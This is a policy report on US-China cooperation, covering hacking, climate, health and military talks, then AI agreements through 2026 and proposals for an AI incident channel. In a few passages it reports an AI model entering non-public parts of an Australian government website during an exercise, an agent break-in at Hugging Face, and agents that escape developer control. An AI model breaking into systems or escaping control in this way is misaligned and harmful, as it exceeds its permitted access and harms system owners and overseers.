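The United States and China together produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases in 2014, and each could use the other's inaction as an excuse for its own. Obama wanted a global agreement that included China, because American opponents of climate policy often said that cuts at home were pointless unless China made cuts too. China's leaders wanted cleaner air, a larger clean-energy industry and international respect.

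In November 2014, Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about 20 percent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement. Each country chose its own target, and neither could punish the other for missing it.

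The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called joint U.S.-China leadership a major contributor to the 2015 Paris Agreement. The White House was praising its own work, but part of its claim is well supported. To take effect, the agreement needed approval from at least 55 countries that produced at least 55 percent of global emissions. The United States and China, which together produced about 38 percent, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

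The effect on emissions is much less clear. China got nearly 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources in 2024, six years ahead of its target date, but its emissions had risen for most of the decade. The Rhodium Group estimated that American emissions in 2024 were about 20 percent below their 2005 level, which left the country on course to miss its target. Cheap natural gas in the United States and industrial policy in China probably changed energy use more than the promises did.

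Outsiders can check emissions reasonably well using fuel statistics, trade data and satellites, but not perfectly. In 2015 China corrected its coal statistics and revealed that it had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than it had reported.

American politics did most of the damage to climate cooperation. Mitch McConnell, about to become the Senate majority leader, called the 2014 deal an "unrealistic plan" as soon as Obama announced it, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. China caused a shorter break in August 2022 by suspending climate talks in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to cooperate on methane and to support a global goal of tripling renewable energy.

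China stayed in the Paris Agreement both times the United States left. It had its own reasons to build solar panels and electric cars, so its energy policy did not depend on American cooperation.

### Public health

After hiding the extent of the SARS epidemic in 2003, China wanted help to build a modern disease-control system, and the United States wanted early warning of new viruses. American specialists worked in Beijing, trained Chinese epidemiologists and helped monitor influenza. This cooperation helped in 2013, when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the H7N9 bird flu virus on the day China announced the first human cases. American scientists could start work on tests and a vaccine without waiting for a sample.

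During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the United States sent about 3,000 troops, and China sent more than 1,000 medical workers. The two countries' teams mostly worked in parallel, under the governments of the affected countries. The following year, the American and Chinese presidents promised to help West African countries rebuild their health systems and to support a new Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which opened in 2017. By 2020 the two countries were quarrelling over the agency too, because China was building its headquarters and American officials feared that China would use the building for spying.

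The two countries had let their cooperation on disease control shrink before COVID-19 appeared. Reuters reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in two years. An American who had worked inside the Chinese disease-control agency left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) includes a plan for a Chinese disease bulletin like the one the CDC publishes. The bulletin did appear, but only in November 2019, about a month before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan.

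Personal contacts between US and Chinese health officials still worked at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. George Gao and Robert Redfield, the heads of the Chinese and US disease-control agencies, spoke by telephone in early January 2020. Redfield offered to send experts, but the Chinese government did not let them in. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released one without permission. International health rules required China to report the outbreak and share information, but the World Health Organization could not force China to admit investigators.

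The two governments then used the pandemic against each other. Trump called COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, its health officials lost one of the few places where they regularly worked with Chinese officials.

More Americans in Beijing might have learned of the outbreak sooner, but they probably could not have overcome official secrecy. Local officials had hidden information from the central government as well as from foreigners. The two agencies had built trust over years, but Gao did not have the authority to make the most important decisions.

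### Military communication

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings of naval and air force officers about safety at sea and in the air. Both sides want to avoid accidents, but American commanders want to operate near China, and Chinese officials would prefer them to stay away.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The 1998 agreement did not prevent the collision and did little to end the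 crisis.

The two countries already had a hotline between their presidents by then, and they added one between their defence ministries in 2008. Chinese leaders have left American calls unanswered in several crises:

- **May 1999:** American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, in what Washington called a mistake. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.
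- **August 2022:** China's defence chiefs did not return calls from their American counterparts during the exercises around Taiwan, *Politico* reported.
- **February 2023:** The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister the same day, and China refused.

Chinese officials may not answer a call in a crisis even when the hotline works, because they generally need the leadership to agree on a position before they speak to foreigners. Refusing a call can also be a protest. Some Chinese strategists think reliable hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China. In June 2023 Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

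Calls between military leaders have sometimes helped. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took that call, perhaps because it offered reassurance and there was no public dispute to protest about.

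Both countries have suspended military contacts to punish each other. The Pentagon cut them back after the 2001 collision, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. China cancelled the maritime talks and other military meetings after Pelosi's visit in August 2022. The maritime talks, last held in December 2021, did not resume until April 2024, according to Clark (2024), in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

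Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military communication. In September 2024 the American commander for the Indo-Pacific spoke to the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. The commander's predecessor had spent three years trying to arrange such a conversation, CBS News reported. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet his US counterpart, Lloyd Austin (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

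Contacts are more regular in 2026. In May, naval and air officers met in Honolulu and reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. In August, Admiral Samuel Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan. U.S. Pacific Command described it as their first in-person meeting.

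A US-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the American side said the two countries had discussed additional channels, but it announced no new ones. Ten days later, a Chinese spokesman praised communication between the two militaries but did not confirm reports that American defence leaders would soon visit China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

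These talks have an advantage over the hacking agreement because each side's crews can see and film how the other behaves. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and reported fewer after the two presidents met that November. This drop does not prove that the talks made flying safer. Risky interceptions had become more frequent before China suspended the talks, and Chinese leaders probably decided to resume talks and take fewer risks in the air for the same political reasons.

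China has also taken some useful steps without a formal agreement. In 2015 Washington's priority was a system of advance notice for ballistic missile launches, but the two sides had not finished it. Even so, China warned the United States in September 2024 before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

### What made cooperation possible?

| | Hacking | Climate | Health | Military communication |
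|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relations at the start** | Tense | Mixed | Fairly good | Improving |
| **Shared danger** | Small, since mainly American companies were losing secrets | Large but slow | Large and sometimes immediate | Accidental war |
| **Evidence of compliance** | Private companies' data, often ambiguous | Energy data and satellites | Mostly what governments chose to share | Each side's own observations |
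| **Leverage** | American sanctions threat | Little | Little | Little, though both sides suspended talks as punishment |
| **Clearest result** | Fewer detected break-ins for about two years | Early start for the Paris Agreement | Faster warning of H7N9 | Regular talks and rules for encounters |
| **Main reason it weakened** | Renewed hacking and a trade dispute | Changes of American president | Secrecy and blame over COVID-19 | Disputes over Taiwan |

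The United States and China reached agreements even when relations were bad. The hacking deal came after a major theft of American records and under threat of sanctions, and the 2023 climate agreement came a year after China suspended climate talks. But unrelated disputes could also interrupt cooperation that neither side had complained about. China stopped talks on methane and on avoiding collisions at sea because of a dispute over Taiwan.

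Shared danger did not reliably lead to cooperation. COVID-19 posed the most immediate danger of any of these cases, yet cooperation on it was among the worst. Each government could gain by blaming the other, and information about how the outbreak began was politically embarrassing for China. The two governments did reach an agreement on hacking, even though the harm fell mainly on one side.

That agreement is the only clear case in which leverage worked. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked, but asked whether China had merely made a tactical move to save the summit. A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. By 2018 Trump was demanding much wider changes to Chinese trade and industrial policy, so keeping the hacking promise alone would not have spared China from tariffs. China may then have had less reason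 to keep it.

None of these arrangements needed strong verification to start. Verification mattered more when one side suspected the other of cheating. FireEye's data gave the Obama administration some grounds to continue with the hacking agreement in 2016. Two years later, similar data could not settle whether China was cheating, because nobody outside the Chinese government could see who had ordered a break-in or who used the stolen files.

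Cooperation lasted longest where a country already wanted to do what it had agreed to do. China kept building clean energy without American encouragement, and both air forces want to avoid losing pilots. Cooperation is easier to sustain in such cases, but the agreements also deserve less credit for the results.

### The agreements that people forget

People who argue for cooperation tend to cite agreements that produced something, so they overstate how often cooperation works. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of outcomes from Xi's 2015 visit partly corrects for this, because it recorded dozens of promises before anyone knew which would succeed.

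Some of the less famous promises were kept. Both countries promised nearly complete bans on ivory imports and exports, and China closed its legal domestic market at the end of 2017. Others failed. The two governments promised to speed up talks on an investment treaty but never finished them. They promised to keep security reviews of foreign investment narrow, but both later widened them. The United States also repeated its commitment to encourage exports of advanced commercial technology to civilian buyers in China, but seven years later it banned sales of the best AI chips to the whole country.

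The pattern on this list is consistent with the idea that rivalry makes cooperation harder as the subject gets closer to economic or military power. But the list leaves out talks that never led to an agreement. For example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, after a single round, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Is any of these cases close to AI?

These cases show that rivals can cooperate, but they are consistent with the claim that rivals rarely accept limits on what makes them powerful. The climate targets came closest to an economic limit, but each country set its own. The military talks cover how ships and aircraft behave when they meet, but do not limit how many either country builds or what they can do.

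The hacking agreement is the nearest comparison with AI, because hacking also has both commercial and military uses. The two presidents dealt with that by forbidding hacking for one purpose and allowing it for others, including military espionage. Nuclear weapons are at least as important to military power as AI, but cooperation on them mostly concerned the security of nuclear material and did not limit either country's arsenal.

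Separating purposes would be harder with AI. A government can order its spies not to pass stolen designs to companies without making them worse at spying. If it agreed not to train a model above a certain level of ability, it would give up both the commercial and military uses of such a model. The more modest cases are better guides to an agreement on accidents, such as the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. But past unanswered calls suggest that officials need advance permission to speak in a crisis.

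## What have the two governments agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is legally binding, and none limits what either country may build. The two governments also planned talks for November 2026, but as of early December there was no clear public record that any had taken place.

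### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi started the official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but announced no agenda or date.

The two governments held a single round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion turned to politics and trade. Afterwards China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States said it had raised Chinese misuse of AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint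 statement or project, though both sides called it constructive.

Each country also supported the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI, so supporting them required little of either government.

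The most important statement of this period came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. One obstacle was that talks with Washington about AI and nuclear security would distance China somewhat from Russia.

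The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice leaders rely on when they make it. It was also a fairly easy promise, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide. It could still be useful if it makes planners in each country less afraid that the other will automate its launches.

Malay Mail (2026) reported that little further cooperation followed. Trump returned to office two months after the Lima meeting. In April 2025, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), noted that the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

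### A second start in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed on a new government dialogue about AI during their Beijing summit in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May, according to the Chinese government's website. Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent described a narrower American aim of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported.

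The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng led both the trade and AI talks, according to China Central Television. Bessent proposed a shared alert system for AI incidents, and the talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent also wanted the two countries to discuss AI agents that escape control, as well as cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026). Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers, not its agents, for the July break-in at Hugging Face.

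Putting senior trade negotiators in charge helps because both men can get quick answers from their presidents, but it also makes the AI talks more vulnerable to a trade dispute. Bessent publicly backed the November curbs on renting chips abroad, so Chinese officials may doubt that he treats AI safety as a separate subject. If neither side brings enough technical experts, the problem Brookings saw in Geneva could return.

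### What each government published in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

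The White House announced the same two steps under different names. Its fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's list does not include this agreement, and Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence".

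The difference in names may not matter much, because Washington now applies its term to all AI. But if an ordinary chatbot helped cause a serious accident, officials could still disagree about whether the accident was an "SI incident".

Neither government announced limits on training or releasing models, restrictions on chips, or inspections, and neither promised to use the channel in particular circumstances. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the Chinese summary does not connect it with AI.

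### Did the November round take place?

Officials seem to have planned the next exchange around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said the United States would consult China there about superintelligence, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The day before the summit, the governments had not yet announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

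Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on superintelligence. These remarks come from the Chinese state news agency's account, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in an article by Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, still described the next round as set for November.

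The two governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. There is no public record of who led a separate round or what came of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on these guardrails in Shenzhen. But the Chinese account contains no such agreement, and Bessent did not use the phrase when he described the meeting to CNBC the next day.

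### A promise about military AI

Bessent did report a different agreement in that interview. According to AsiaOne, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

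These are three different promises. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the attack satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first if nobody approved the targets. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first version too, though few people would call that a major military action. The first version would go beyond a 2023 Pentagon directive, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not require a person to approve every shot.

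China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. In the Chinese account, Xi's remark about human control concerned AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even a loose promise would still be a change, because in February 2026 both countries declined to join 35 others in a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain.

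### What would happen after an alert?

Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He made no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). China's September summary does not mention model testing or human judgment, so these may be American proposals that Beijing has not yet accepted.

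Bessent also said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes found that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents are serious enough to report, or what either side must do after an alert.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for American espionage. A quick call from Washington might have prevented that mistake, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and if Chinese officials had believed the explanation.

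Experts in both countries worry about this kind of mistake. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have no shared idea of when to report an incident or how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

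### How firm are the commitments?

No legislature has approved any of these commitments as a treaty, and a later president could drop any of them. They do differ in how specific they are and how easily the other side could detect a breach.

| Commitment | Binding? | Specific? | Can the other side check it? | Observed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks on AI risks (2023)** | No | Only a promise to talk | Yes | One round, then none for more than two years |
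| **Support for each other's UN resolutions (2024)** | No | General goals only | Sponsorship, yes; later actions, hardly | Both resolutions passed |
| **Human control of nuclear use (2024)** | No | Yes on the decision, no on warnings and advice | Hardly, since launch procedures are secret | No public sign of a breach |
| **AI dialogue (2026)** | No | A topic and a month | Yes | Talks in New York; no clear record of a separate November round |
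| **AI incident channel (2026)** | No | No threshold or duty to warn | Partly, since each side can test whether the other answers | No public sign that it is working |
| **Humans in military AI decisions (2026)** | No | No, as Bessent worded it in several ways | Hardly, since software can change unseen | Not confirmed by China |

The promises in the table that are easy to check are mostly promises to meet or talk. Those that would matter most in a war are hard to check because they concern secret procedures and software. Use of an incident channel could be partly checked. The Chinese government could not tell whether Washington had reported every serious incident, but it would eventually learn about some that Washington had kept quiet.

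### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Some Chinese institutions welcomed the dialogue warmly. Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Fudan University thought the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic setting for strategic talks. Chinese experts whose views were collected by the newsletter AI Safety in China were more cautious. They considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic but thought talks on narrow risks could work. One favoured incident reporting and early warning but did not want "AI security" to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and scientific exchange.

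American opinion on an AI channel with China does not divide neatly by party. Semafor found that even supporters were wary of trusting China, while some critics thought a dialogue could backfire. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That would let each side find out whether the other gives useful answers before either takes a larger risk.

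Asia Times reported that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway. They were right about the controls: the new chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A *China Daily* editorial that month supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports.

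Tsinghua CISS warns that if the United States and China treat each other's AI products as threats, their companies will be less willing to share information about accidents. It sees this danger in actions by both governments. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

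The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In September the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. This makes a worldwide agreement unlikely for now, but the two countries could still warn each other about accidents.

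China's response to the chip rule gives one good reason for hope. In 2022 and 2024, China suspended talks on other subjects because of disputes over Taiwan. This time, Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip controls and still called for more coordination on AI risks. That is some evidence that Beijing wants the dialogue for its own reasons, although the evidence would be stronger if either government had published a result from November.

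## Which proposals could make the relationship more stable?

Proposals for handling AI accidents have the best chance of working soon, because each government can try them without committing to much and stop if the other abuses them. Agreed limits on AI development could do more to prevent a race, but they would need inspections that neither government has accepted and equipment that engineers have not finished building. Proposals to calm economic fears need no new technology, but both governments would have to give up some of their power to cut supplies without warning.

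### An AI incident channel

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh offer a design for the kind of channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A hacking agent that escaped its developers' control could qualify, but a model that gradually became less accurate would not. An attack that one government had clearly ordered would be handled through other channels.

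In one version of the design, the State Department would run the American end with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which already deals with the leading developers. China's Foreign Ministry would receive the warning and bring in experts from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to interrupt military contacts.

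The channel would have to be faster than the telephone link between the two defence ministries, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call. International health rules give a government 48 hours to assess a possible emergency and another 24 to report it, but an AI agent could break into many computers in that time. A better target would be a short first message within an hour or two, followed by a fuller explanation once engineers have one. Elmgren and Koh would keep reporting voluntary, so the target would be unenforceable.

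A channel for reporting failures would require each government to admit some that it would rather hide. Regular messages when nothing is wrong would at least show whether the other side answers. But a government can pass on only what its companies tell it, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped. They would still start building the channel now, because that will take time too.

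A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack as an accident. The warning could still be useful if it included technical details, such as the network addresses that a runaway agent was using. The receiving country could then block the agent whether or not it believed the explanation.

China might refuse to answer during a dispute over Taiwan, as it has before. Elmgren and Koh think this is less likely if both governments believe they need the channel. There is some evidence that China does. Its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control".

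Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose supporting the channel with regular meetings at which officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the talks on safety at sea, which have lasted since 1998 despite a long suspension over Taiwan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to develop "a habit of talking".

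### Military tests and nuclear command

Military AI could cause a crisis, such as a collision between armed drones near Taiwan, that a civilian channel would struggle to handle. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that the armed response to a first accident may also use AI, which could itself fail or provoke the other side. It recommends that governments agree on how to rank such dangers, and notes that one common method is to multiply each danger's probability by the harm it would do.

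Suppose a drone collision has a 20 percent chance of happening in a year and would do 1 unit of harm, while a false nuclear warning has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a war that would do 100,000 units. The expected harm is 0.2 units from the collision and 10 from the false warning. Nuclear command would come first on this measure, although the two armed forces may find it easier to start with drones.

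It would help if the United States and China notified each other before large outdoor tests of AI systems, such as drone swarms or groups of uncrewed ships. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the date and the areas of launch and impact. Similar notices for AI systems would reveal some of each military's schedule but nothing about its software. Radar, satellites and nearby ships could usually show whether a government had kept its promise. A promise to announce tests run on computers would be worth much less, because outsiders could not observe them.

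An announced test could also be cover for an attack. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in 2022. Limits on the size and length of each test would reduce this danger, and armed forces can stay alert during a test they know about.

Rules for encounters with naval drones would help too. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. With more drones at sea, the two navies could agree in advance how close uncrewed vessels may come to other ships and how quickly each side must return a captured one. They could monitor compliance the way they already monitor encounters between crewed ships.

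The two governments could extend their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to cover the information behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself. Each could promise that people would check any AI-generated warning against an independent source before reporting it to leaders as a confirmed attack. They could also promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Checking warnings would leave leaders a few minutes less to respond to a real attack, and the promise not to hack would require each side to give up a possible weapon.

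Neither side could verify the first promise by inspecting the other's launch procedures, but each has its own reason to keep it, because a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake. The two sides could also compare general methods for testing warning systems, much as American officials once described nuclear locks to Moscow. The promise about hacking is weaker, since a government might want to keep the option of hacking for a war and would probably keep it in secret.

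### Shared testing and safety research

To make AI systems safer, the two countries could compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without revealing the results. Brookings recommended in July 2026 that the new government talks stay a modest exchange of technical methods and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress wanted officials to discuss shared safety research and how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

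The obvious worry is that such cooperation would help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four versions of this worry. Joint work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They then consider four areas of research.

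| Area | Main risks | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods of verification** | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Better |
| **Protocols and best practices** | Few, since they mostly record what both sides know, though a country could push a standard that favours its own companies | Better |
| **Shared computers and software** | A partner could use them to build stronger models or tamper with them | Harder |
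| **Tests of AI models** | Methods that bring out a model's best performance could improve the rival's models, and tests of hacking ability could expose secrets | Harder |

Testing methods carry a risk because a method that shows how dangerous a model could be may also make it more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the idea into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as checking whether a model produces false or biased content. To make sabotage harder, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

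The ranking comes from reasoning about each area rather than measuring what past partners gained. It also leaves out most of the benefits. Protocols are low-risk partly because they contain little that is new, so the safest subject may not be the most valuable. Research on verification looks better on both risk and benefit, since neither country is likely to trust monitoring equipment that only the other has designed.

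If the United States and China promised to let each other test their leading models, Chinese testers would gain more than American ones. American testers can already download and study Kimi K3 and other leading Chinese models without permission, but the best American models are closed.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies such as groups of legal scholars. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two researchers then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

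| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Unreliable systems; users who lack information about them | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, fragile or unexplainable systems | Testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, labels on AI-generated content |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Liability, disclosure, risk assessments, controls on data and computing power |

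The two countries agreed most on ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, they often used similar words for different concerns. The concern in American documents was whether AI would make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but grouped this information with gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing and on keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. They would leave commercial product safety to standards bodies, and newer ideas such as limits on computing power to experts outside government.

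Much of the study's American evidence is out of date. Of 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from a Biden order that Trump cancelled in January 2025. Chinese officials have meanwhile shown more concern about losing control of AI. The study is therefore a better guide to where talks could begin than to what the two governments think now. Agreement on paper also may not lead to agreement in talks. A former American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

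### Predictable controls and assured supplies

Washington could make its export controls less alarming without removing them. It could review chip limits on a fixed date each year, announce most changes months ahead and let old rules expire unless officials renew them. China could do the same for its controls on mineral exports. Both sets of rules are public, so each government could easily see whether the other was following the timetable. The two governments made a small start in August 2023, when they began exchanging information about how they enforce their export controls.

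Announcing new restrictions in advance would let buyers stockpile the affected goods. This is a good reason not to give notice for the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but it matters much less for ordinary electronics. The two governments could therefore list goods that they promise not to restrict except in a declared emergency. Each would also have to avoid declaring emergencies too often.

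Assurances about supply would do more to stabilize the relationship. After the 2025 Busan summit, the White House said China had agreed to issue general licenses for rare earths and several other minerals, which would mean American buyers did not have to apply for each shipment. Washington could offer similar licenses for civilian goods that Chinese factories need.

A country can break a promise to sell, so goods already delivered are more reassuring. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. Rare earths would suit a similar reserve because they are cheap.

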